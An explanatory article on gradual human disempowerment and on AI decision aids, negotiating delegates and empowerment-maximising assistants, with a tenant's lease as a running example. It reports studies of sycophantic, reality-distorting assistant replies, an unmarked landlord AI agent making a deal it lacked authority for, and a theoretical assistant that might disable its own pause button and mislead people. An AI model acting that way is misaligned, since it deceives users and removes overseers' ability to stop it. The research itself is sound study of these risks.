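# Strengthening human agency against disempowerment: decision aids, AI negotiators and their risks

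## Why people could lose influence, and the proposal to strengthen them

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. Most people could end up with little say over how they live even if every AI system did what its owner asked, so this risk differs from the better-known worry about AI systems that disobey or deceive their makers. One proposed answer is to strengthen people's agency, meaning their capacity to form aims, choose between real options and affect what happens through their choices. The proposal would give people their own AI to help them decide, negotiate for them and find agreements with others.

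The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues released in January 2025. They later published a peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present. First, people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, none of the systems can run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to take part. They suspect that this second, implicit kind of steering, which is easy to overlook because it has never been absent, matters more than the first.

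In the United States, labour has earned about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP. Most people can buy goods such as coffee because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere, and production shifts towards what its new recipients want.

States depend on people too. Their need for taxpayers, soldiers and clerks gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship has to staff its police with people who might refuse an order. Rentier states, which live off oil or similar income instead of their citizens' taxes, are the closest thing to evidence of what happens when this dependence weakens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less reason to listen to anyone else. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends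 the comparison to AI, arguing that a government that lives off taxes on AI capital would lose its incentive to look after its citizens. The paper goes too far in listing Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. The Gulf states better illustrate that a government can keep its citizens fairly comfortable and still give them little say. Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

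Culture has depended on people to spread customs and ideas, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This check weakens once AI systems produce, select and consume a large share of culture.

People could lose influence even if no AI has bad intentions. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a plausible sequence of events. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its rivals, and politicians use AI advisers and win elections, so others copy them. Some years later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the AI's strategy was better.

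Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state tried to repair the economic harm, for example by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, the problem would move from the economy to the state. People would rely on the state for their living while the state no longer relied on them for revenue, so the state would have leverage over people rather than the other way around.

The argument is mostly conceptual, with history as its main support, and 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption. The argument can also work with a weaker assumption, that AI becomes good enough to replace most human work, even if it then stops improving. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), a follow-up by Raymond Douglas,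 the original paper's joint first author, collects objections that readers raised. One is that the economy will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. This may be right, and it is a good answer to the fear of poverty, but it doesn't address the loss of influence. If output grew tenfold while the share that reaches people fell from 60 per cent to 12, people would be twice as rich, but the share of the economy they direct would be a fifth of what it was.

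### Four kinds of response

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible responses into four kinds, having warned at the outset that "no one has a concrete plausible plan".

The first is measurement, since people could easily miss a loss this slow. The paper suggests tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of widely consumed media that people created. It also suggests tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether a citizen can still follow it. These measures have no outside reference point, so nobody knows what values would show that human influence is too low.

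A second response is to limit AI's influence directly. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, or tax AI revenues progressively and spend the money on keeping people involved. The token tax mentioned above is one such limit, and *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to pass it pre-emptively, while they still have a reason to. The weakness of all these limits is that they depend on the state being responsive to people, and according to the disempowerment argument, that responsiveness will erode.

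Kulveit and colleagues call limits mostly stopgaps, for two other reasons. First, limits give up value, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get round them. If a human had to approve every bank loan, for example, human review would add less and less as AI got better at judging loans. The bank would drift towards employing someone who approves whatever the AI recommends, which would follow the rule but defeat its purpose. Second, limits work only if most countries adopt them. If only some do, the strongest economies may end up being the ones whose populations have the least influence. Douglas is blunter about red tape, calling it "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". A stopgap can still give people time to build something better.

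The broadest proposal is "ecosystem alignment", which means working out how a civilisation of interacting people, institutions and AI systems could keep serving human values. It is more a research programme than a policy, and its proponents concede that they lack a compelling picture of what success would look like.

The remaining option is to strengthen human influence, which is attractive because it need not slow anybody down. If competition favours whoever has the more capable AI, people could be given capable AI.

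### What strengthening people would involve

The paper's list under this heading is short, and its items are at very different stages. The first item is democratic processes that are faster, more representative and more robust. Speed matters because a legislature that takes two years to respond to a change in the economy has little control over an economy that changes monthly. The second is a requirement that AI systems or their outputs be understandable, so that people can still find their own way through law, institutions and science. This requirement is in effect a limit on which systems can be used. If an incomprehensible system performs better, a rule against it gives up that performance, so the reasoning about stopgaps applies again.

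The authors then propose AI delegates that would advocate for a person's interests "with high fidelity" and also keep up with the competition that is pushing people out. These two demands conflict, because a delegate that keeps checking what its user wants will be faithful but slow.

They also want institutions that are more robust to "human obsolescence", though they do not say how to build them. Norway is the hopeful precedent, and Douglas lists it among the historical cases he would like somebody to study. They also propose tools for foresight and for collective bargaining, such as conditional prediction markets. In these markets, people bet on what will happen if a government adopts a given policy, and the prices serve as a forecast for each option. Finally, they want research into how people relate to the larger systems they belong to.

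Kulveit and colleagues qualify their own list by warning that making it easier for people to influence a system does not guarantee that the system will serve them better. For example, a direct democracy would follow public opinion closely, so if AI-driven media had already distorted public opinion, the state's decisions would be distorted too.

Douglas's list of May 2025 is about technology. He thinks AI will open the door to seven things:

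- provable neutrality
- "superhuman mediation, bargaining, and arbitration"
- privacy-preserving disclosure
- the synthesis of information on an enormous scale
- some kinds of automated research
- some kinds of human augmentation
- mechanisms for coordination and collective decisions

He lists them without explanation and promises to say more later. Privacy-preserving disclosure would let someone prove a fact without handing over the data behind it, as when a tenant shows that she earns three times the rent without producing her payslips. Most of the list concerns dealings between people, and only human augmentation is clearly about making an individual more capable. Elsewhere in the post he guesses that perfectly frictionless trade, for instance through AI delegates that bargain efficiently, would greatly reduce many of the dangers from advanced AI, "but not all of them".

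Wheeler (2025), at the British government research agency ARIA, makes the case for building tools and protocols for collective deliberation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *What would success look like?* reports on a retreat whose participants wanted to start with low-stakes uses and suggested pilots in California, Taiwan and Estonia. They also asked how the same tools might affect the durability of authoritarian regimes.

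### Who does what: a lease as an example

Suppose a tenant's lease is about to end. She pays 1,500 a month, the landlord wants 1,650, and she has to reply.

An adviser is an AI system that recommends a move and leaves the decision to the person. It might read a tenant's lease, look up rents on her street and suggest that she offer 1,560 for a two-year term. She can send that offer, change it or ignore it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, define such roles by who proposes and who decides. They add a coach. With a coach, the tenant drafts her reply first, and the system criticises it before she sends it.

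A delegate is an AI agent that negotiates or acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, without asking for approval at each step. Our tenant might tell her delegate that she will pay up to 1,600 and wants the bathroom ceiling mended, then learn the next morning what it has agreed to. The landlord may have a delegate as well.

A mediator is a neutral system that hears all parties and proposes agreements. It might learn from the landlord that one empty month would cost most of the extra rent the increase brings in over a year, and from the tenant that she would happily stay for three years. It could then propose a three-year lease at 1,560, which either of them could refuse.

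Landlords already use something close to AI delegates, though the legal position is uncertain. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, 2026) relays a local television station's report on Laura Mack, a tenant in North Carolina who owed about $4,000 in rent. The leasing office emailed her that paying on 30 November would be fine, but days later she received an eviction notice. The landlord's AI agent had written the email, which wasn't marked as coming from an AI, and the leasing office said the agent had granted the extension by mistake. Mack has gone to court to reverse the eviction. The case depends on whether a principal can refuse to honor what its delegate agreed to.

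### Better decisions, better deals and lasting influence

Writing about AI and empowerment often conflates three aims, but a tool can serve one without helping the others.

A better decision suits the person's own aims and the facts. For the tenant, the best decision might be to move closer to her job instead of renewing. Help with such decisions is widely available, but its quality varies. Bouzekrai (2026), in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, describes a client who came to a University of Sussex housing clinic with nine legal grounds for her dispute, which AI had helped her set out clearly and confidently. The issues were real, though some of the advice was incomplete and some was subtly but significantly wrong.

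A better deal leaves the person further above her fallback, which is what she gets if the parties reach no agreement. The two sides divide the gain according to their bargaining power, by a simple formula. A good deal can still be a bad decision, as when she gets an excellent price on a flat she should have turned down.

People like her have lasting influence if they can still change the terms on which landlords let housing, through law, through organising, or because landlords need them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people could remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority while losing their effective influence, and the loss would be permanent only if they also had no realistic means of winning it back. The paper adds that an overall measure of human influence does not show how that influence is distributed among people.

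People can lose influence over a service even as it becomes more convenient. Bisaha (2026), in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, interviewed Brian Pace, a tenant in a Los Angeles complex of more than 4,000 units where a chatbot called Liv now answers maintenance requests first. When a hallway flooded, Pace texted a photograph and a crew arrived within the hour. When water poured through his own ceiling, the chatbot offered to transfer his call and then hung up, and he had to keep trying until he reached a human. He now gets better service for routine matters, but he has lost a way to make somebody respond, and he says he is easier to ignore. This is one tenant's account, and the landlord did not respond to requests for comment, but it illustrates the larger worry about people losing influence.

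The argument for gradual disempowerment is about lasting influence, but most of the available tools are meant to help people with decisions and deals. AI assistance might even speed up the loss of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If those teams outcompete others because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work drifts away from what people want even though a person took part in all of it.

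Cooperation is the more hopeful route. Ammann, one of the original paper's six authors, wrote *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* (2026) with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. The essay argues that AI advocates are not enough without shared infrastructure to lower transaction costs, the costs of finding the other parties, settling terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. It is disputed whether this would be enough for a whole society, partly because firms and states would have advocates too. It is easier to picture in one apartment complex. If a delegate writes a better complaint for Pace, he is still one tenant among thousands. But if a few hundred of his neighbours could find one another, agree on a demand and trust each other to withhold rent together, the landlord would have to put a human on the phone.

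## AI that helps people decide, and when it weakens their judgement

Before tenants can agree on a demand, each has to work out what she wants and what is likely to happen if she holds out for it. AI could help with both. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes nineteen tools for reasoning and coordination. Eight would help people make decisions, and ordinary chatbots already do rough versions of several of these.

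### The tools

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes five of the eight under the name "angels-on-the-shoulder". All five are meant to help people make decisions they will still stand by later. A recommender would ask users after a few days which posts and videos had been worth their time and use the answers to choose new ones, whereas most feeds today select for what keeps people scrolling. A reflection coach would let the user do most of the talking, ask questions and sometimes push back. A "guardian angel" would monitor email, messages and documents and warn users when they are about to do something they may regret. Its simplest version is a plug-in that detects an angry email and suggests waiting until tomorrow. The other two are a personal tutor and an automated briefing on whatever decision the user faces.

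A companion article, Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness, adds three more tools. A forecasting tool would take a question in everyday language, make it precise enough to check, and return a probability. A scenario planner would simulate a situation hundreds of times, with language models playing the people involved and a "game master" model determining the results of their choices. It would then report which outcomes kept recurring and what made the difference between them. The third tool would use public records to suggest the motives behind a news story.

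Forethought says that it is often best to inform people well and let them decide, because outsourcing decisions entirely could lead to gradual disempowerment if it went too far. It also warns of "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate their users. Users may find it hard to tell the two apart. For example, a warning that stops a tenant from sending her landlord an angry email might save her from a mistake, or it might make her easier for the landlord to ignore.

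### A briefing from start to finish

Suppose the tenant whose lease is ending has two offers. She can pay 1,560 a month for two years, or 1,650 for one year. She asks for a briefing.

To gather context, the system in Forethought's sketch first has a short conversation with her, searches her email and any other files she has shared with it, and does some preliminary research. It finds the draft lease, which charges two months' rent if she leaves early, but misses her second interview next week for a job in another city, because she arranged it by phone. Forethought counts missing context of this kind as one of the two big obstacles to a good briefing, since people often find it hard to put the relevant facts into words.

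The system then analyses what tends to happen to tenants in her position and what the landlord stands to gain or lose. It adds options she hadn't thought of, such as asking for a cheaper exit clause, and looks for the weak points in each option. The other obstacle arises at this stage, because language models are good at standard advice for standard situations but get worse as the answer depends more on the details.

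Finally, the system writes a brief that sets out the best options, the trade-offs and how confident it is about each point. The tenant can expand any part of it, or change an assumption and run the analysis again.

The missing interview could reverse the advice. Assume the landlord would renew the one-year lease at the same rent. If she stays for two years, the longer lease saves her 90 a month, or 2,160 in all. If she leaves after one year, it saves her 1,080 but costs her a penalty of 3,120, so she is 2,040 worse off. Let *p* be the probability that she leaves after a year. On average, the longer lease is cheaper if

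(1 − *p*) × 2,160 > *p* × 2,040,

which is true when *p* is below about 51 per cent. A system that knows nothing about the interview might use the share of tenants who move in a typical year, say 30 per cent, and recommend the longer lease. If it had known, it might have put the figure at 65 per cent and recommended the shorter one.

Forethought expects people to sanity-check early versions of these briefings. The tenant knows about the interview, so she could catch this mistake, but only if she asks where the 30 per cent came from.

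### How far to trust the forecasts

In February 2026 Forethought, which wants people to build AI forecasting systems, described current ones as "comparable to strong human performers". That judgement comes with a large qualification, because the systems' calibration is inconsistent and they often fail to recognise when a question is unlike anything they have learned from. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 per cent chance, about 30 per cent of them happen.

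Good calibration isn't enough, however. If 30 per cent of tenants move each year, a system that gives every tenant a 30 per cent chance of moving is perfectly calibrated but of little use to any of them. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, penalises this. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The blanket forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.21. A system that gave 80 per cent to the tenants who went on to move and 10 per cent to the rest would score about 0.02.

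Developers can score forecasting systems against what actually happened and train them on the results, which is why Forethought expects forecasting to improve. But a good record on elections or inflation would be weak evidence that a system can predict the tenant's own coming year. Scenario planning is even harder to check, since nobody can know whether a scenario for 2030 was informative until 2030, and any bias in the game master affects everything that follows.

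Most people now rely on intuition and pundits, and Forethought argues that even a mediocre AI forecaster could improve on those. The bigger doubt is who will have access to a good one. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, partly because the tools may need a lot of computing power. Qureshi's 80,000 Hours profile, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, adds that firms may build forecasting tools for financial trading without encouragement, but have much less commercial reason to build them for other questions.

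A commenter on Forethought's newsletter who has worked in scenario planning argues that much of its value comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future for a while. The commenter worries that if AI did this for them, they might lose the skill and consider fewer options, even if the AI tools worked.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of how AI help can go wrong, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote it with two from outside the company. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

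The researchers checked whether the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, which they call reality distortion. They also checked whether the user handed over moral judgements to the AI, or actions that express personal values, such as writing a message to a partner. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards. They point out that a doctor has the same kind of potential to harm a patient.

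Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports that the most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and around 5 per cent of those about health, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

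The researchers could see that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had taken an action that didn't fit their values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then come back to say "it wasn't me". These figures probably understate the harm, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

The ratings may be the most worrying result. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, but this was almost inevitable because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, which suggests that they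 hadn't noticed. This is also a problem for Forethought's idea of judging tools by what users endorse later, since someone whom an AI has convinced that his neighbours are spying on him may still be just as grateful for its help a month later.

Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a system that predicts which answers people will like. Researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers. They then generated 32 answers to each and let a standard preference model choose among them. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as the answers overall. So this kind of training doesn't seem to make assistants much more disempowering, but it doesn't fix the problem either.

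The rates are rough. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale this is a weak test, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. In conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear. The assistants may have changed, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Complaints about failures at ordinary tasks may also have made up less of the sample as models failed less often.

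Transcripts also can't show what would have happened without the AI, so researchers need experiments. *Who's in Charge?* cites one by Cheng and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which dealt with people's real conflicts with others. Talking to an AI that flattered them and took their side made people less willing to repair the relationship, a change in judgement they might well regret. *Who's in Charge?* also cites two randomised trials of longer AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues (both 2025). Neither found a lasting benefit to well-being, though Luettgau's team found that people readily followed the AI's personal advice. None of this shows whether people get worse at deciding for themselves once they stop using the AI.

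### How assistants behave when a user's agency is at stake

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assistants instead of their users. They chose six behaviours they think support agency, and had one AI model write 500 short user messages to test each. They sent all 3,000 messages to 25 models. Another AI model marked each answer out of ten, deducting points for each fault.

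| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a dense paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision, and gives reasons why it should | 39.2% |
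| Encourage learning | Asks for help in working out an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship with the assistant | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

The most encouraging result was for asking clarifying questions, even though that measure had the lowest average. Twelve of the older models almost never asked one, but four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62 and 81 per cent. An assistant that asks for missing information is much more likely to learn about the tenant's interview.

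Newer models weren't better at everything. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 per cent on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7. Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but came last on avoiding value manipulation. They averaged 59.5 per cent on deferring important decisions, compared with 17.8 for xAI's. The newest models tested date from the summer of 2025, so the scores show how uneven these behaviours are more reliably than they predict what any current assistant will do.

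People also disagree about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to mark 900 of the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between each person's marks and the average of the others' was only 0.32. The AI marker's agreement was higher, at 0.58. This supports using it as a stand-in for an average person, though the average person may be wrong about what supports agency.

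The test on important decisions shows why people might disagree. The typical answer expressed hesitation but still recommended something. An adviser is supposed to do that, and the tenant may well want a recommendation. Sturgeon and colleagues worry that someone who has said she will act on the answer, as these simulated users do, is no longer the real source of her decision. They don't want developers to treat the scores as targets, and some users might reasonably prefer an assistant that scores lower.

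### Ordinary reliance and lost judgement

People rely on others' judgement all the time, and most of them are better off for it. A tenant who hires a solicitor keeps her agency without having to learn housing law. *Who's in Charge?* takes this view of reliance in general, and treats losing a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on those values. Sailors who switched from the stars to GPS lost a skill but could still go where they wanted.

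The case for worrying is that AI aids affect more kinds of decisions than GPS does. Someone whose GPS fails usually finds out when she arrives at the wrong place. But she may never discover that an AI briefing on a lease, a job or a marriage was bad, and she has stopped practising the skill she would need to catch the mistake. This fits the exception that *Who's in Charge?* allows, so the two sides disagree more about how often the exception applies than about principle.

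Whether people can still tell good advice from bad is a better measure of a decision aid's effect on their judgement than average decision quality or user ratings, neither of which can settle the question. Suppose a tenant faces a series of choices between two options, and her aid is right 90 per cent of the time. At first she follows it in 90 per cent of the cases where it is right and 40 per cent of those where it is wrong, so she chooses correctly 87 per cent of the time. Six months later she follows it in 98 per cent of the cases where it is right and 95 per cent of those where it is wrong. She now chooses correctly 89 per cent of the time, but she has almost stopped catching the aid's errors. If the aid's accuracy then fell to 70 per cent, she would choose correctly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent if she had kept her old habits.

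A trial could measure this by planting errors in the advice at the start and again after months of use, with a control group that didn't use the aid in between. Researchers should also take the aid away at the end and test how well people decide alone. If people did worse alone but still caught the planted errors, they would be like the sailors with GPS. If they had stopped catching errors while the control group hadn't, the aid would have reduced their agency somewhat, however good its advice was on average. Housing disputes would suit such a trial because solicitors could identify the wrong advice, and using invented cases would keep the planted errors from harming real tenants.

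## Training assistants to widen a person's options

The briefing on the tenant's lease contained bad advice because the system had no information about her job interview. An assistant could have helped her without that information by persuading the landlord to accept a cheaper exit clause, which would have left her free to take the job or turn it down. Some researchers want to train assistants to increase what a person is able to do, without first working out what that person wants.

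Assistants usually infer a person's goal from her behaviour and then help her reach it, which works badly if the guess is wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that she wants B. A robot that instead tried to widen her options would open both. Opening A or D would add no options, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

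### Measuring options in bits

To train an assistant this way, developers need a number for how much a person can do. The standard choice is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. In this technical sense, a person's empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between her next *n* actions and the state that results:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*Aⁿ*; *S′* | *s*), with the maximum taken over *p*(*aⁿ* | *s*).

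- *s* is the current state of the world, such as where she is standing and which doors are open.
- *Aⁿ* is the sequence of her next *n* actions.
- *S′* is the state of the world after those actions.
- *p*(*aⁿ* | *s*) is a way of choosing the actions, which gives each possible sequence a probability.
- *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that an observer would learn about the resulting state by finding out her actions.
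- The maximum picks whichever *p* makes *I* largest, so empowerment measures what she could bring about, whatever she is likely to do.

Mutual information is *H*(*S′* | *s*) − *H*(*S′* | *Aⁿ*, *s*), the observer's uncertainty about the result before learning her actions minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

In a deterministic world, the same actions always lead to the same state, so the second term is zero. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. If she can reach four rooms, she has 2 bits of empowerment, which rises to 3 bits if an assistant opens a door that lets her reach eight. Each doubling adds one bit, so going from four rooms to eight counts as much as going from 400 to 800.

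A person's empowerment falls when her actions have unreliable effects. Suppose a lift serves two floors. If it always goes to the floor she selects, the buttons give her 1 bit of empowerment. If it goes to the wrong floor one time in ten, they give her about 0.53 bits. If it goes to a random floor whichever button she presses, they give her none, even though she can still end up on either floor.

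### Early tests in games

Du and colleagues added the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the assistant's reward. They first tested this on a grid where a simulated person was surrounded by blocks that only the assistant could move. When she started in the middle with a block on each side, the empowerment assistant helped her reach her goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that had to infer her goal from two candidates had the same success rate and took only 2.6 steps. But she reached her goal in just 55 per cent of trials when it wasn't among the candidates, and in 50 per cent when every square was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant had put a block on her goal square. She waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence about her goal, so they stayed stuck.

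Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot that couldn't see the flags shared the controls. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so as a substitute the researchers simulated ten random futures from each position and measured how far apart the lander's final positions were. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with a copilot trained on this substitute, compared with 17 per cent with a copilot trained without it. Players also reported more control over the lander, but that difference wasn't significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked.

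If the empowerment term had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Du and colleagues attribute this to an excessive priority on stability, but the objective itself also rewards hovering, because a lander in the air can still reach many landing sites and landing rules out all but one.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the idea work in more complex settings. They dropped the maximum from the definition and measured how much the person's actual behaviour affects what happens later, which they call effective empowerment. They trained neural networks to estimate it from experience, and tested their assistant only with simulated partners, not real people. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated partner scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with one that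 used the earlier *AvE* method.

Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, but it does not distinguish habit from lack of choice. Someone who turns left at the same corner every morning has zero effective empowerment there because her action is completely predictable, even though she could turn right whenever she liked.

Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees that people do reasonably well at their goals on average. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world, but real goals are much more concentrated. Most tenants, for example, care far more about whether they can afford to stay than about the exact position of the doormat.

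### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Its method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

To build the training data, the researchers cut a finished program off at a random point and used a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that followed. They kept the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to suggest only that stretch. For example, suppose the threshold is 80 per cent and the next three tokens have probabilities of 98, 97 and 95 per cent. Their combined probability is about 90 per cent, so the suggestion includes all three. If the fourth token has a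 probability of 60 per cent, the combined probability drops to about 54 per cent, so the suggestion ends after the third.

In simulations with another language model as the programmer, Empower nearly tripled the success rate on difficult problems compared with ordinary fine-tuning, an average increase of 192 per cent. Eighteen people then tried both assistants without knowing which was which, and 78 per cent said they would enjoy using Empower more. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

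The alternative was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. It made about 333 suggestions per person, compared with 208 from the trained model, and its suggestions were almost twice as long. The study is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that says less and stops when it is unsure. It is weaker evidence for empowerment as a general aim, because a developer could have reached the same rule by trying to make the assistant less annoying.

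The mathematical link between predictability and empowerment is also loose. Writing a predictable token gives a programmer little empowerment, but so can writing an unpredictable one. For example, a model may be unable to predict what she will name a variable, even if little depends on the name. Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to agents that take predictable actions on a user's behalf, but they tested it only on competitive programming problems.

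### When more options are worse

Suppose a landlord offers to let a tenant choose among eight paint colours if she gives up the right to leave before the lease ends. An assistant that measured her options in bits would recommend the deal, because the choice of colour counts as 3 bits and the choice to stay or leave counts as only 1.

People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having children for that reason. People often use their agency this way, as when they marry, train for a profession or sign a long lease because they want what the commitment brings.

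A long menu can be a problem in itself, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that allows for this. For each goal a person might have, the assistant estimates the probability *v* that she would achieve it if she wanted to, given her own limitations and how others behave. Her power in bits is

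*W* = log₂ Σ *v*²,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Two goals that she can achieve for certain give her 1 bit, while four goals at 50 per cent each give her none.

Suppose a person picks the option she wants 88 per cent of the time from a menu of two, 60 per cent from a menu of six and 28 per cent from a menu of twenty. Her power is about 0.63 bits with two options, 1.11 with six and 0.65 with twenty, so the assistant would offer her six. It would offer a longer menu to someone who chooses more carefully.

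This deals with overload, but it doesn't give leaving a lease more weight than choosing a paint colour. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised measure from explicit axioms. Their neutrality axiom requires that power depend only on how achievable the various goals are, not on what they are, because people's goals change and an AI may misread them. To give the lease more weight, developers would need a view about what tenants want, which the approach is meant to avoid. But a rough view may be enough, since even without knowing a particular tenant, developers can guess that she cares more about being able to move out. Du and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches, so that an assistant infers goals when it can do so accurately and widens options when it can't.

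Counting options also doesn't show whether a person's choices are her own. *Who's in Charge?* defines disempowerment by whether people act on their authentic values, so by its standard someone misled by an AI could gain options and still lose agency.

Heitzig and Potham's measure counts the assistant's help as part of the person's power. They expect that an assistant which considered itself very useful might therefore disable its own pause button, because people could do less while it was paused. It might also mislead people about how others will behave, if the false belief helped them coordinate. Because its help counts as their power, the assistant also has little incentive to make people less dependent on it. To address this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant plan as if it might one day start acting at random or even against people's interests, which would give it a reason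 to teach them to manage without it.

These are predictions from theory. The paper's only experiment had one simulated person behind a locked door on a small grid. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

### What happens to bystanders

Suppose an assistant books the tenant a viewing at every available flat in her area to keep her options open. She may go to only two, but other people looking for a home have fewer slots to choose from.

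Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this kind of side effect on small grids with walls and movable boxes. Each grid had an assistant, the user it served and a bystander with her own goals. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected where she would be three steps later, and counted her as disempowered if that effect was smaller with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

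They also proved when this must happen, and the proof doesn't require the assistant to know that the bystander exists. Suppose that, over a whole game, an assistant takes ten more actions that help the user and hurt the bystander than a random assistant would, and the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each. She loses at least 2 bits in total from these actions, so if everything else the assistant does gives her back at most 1.5 bits, she ends up at least half a bit worse off.

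The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
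| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

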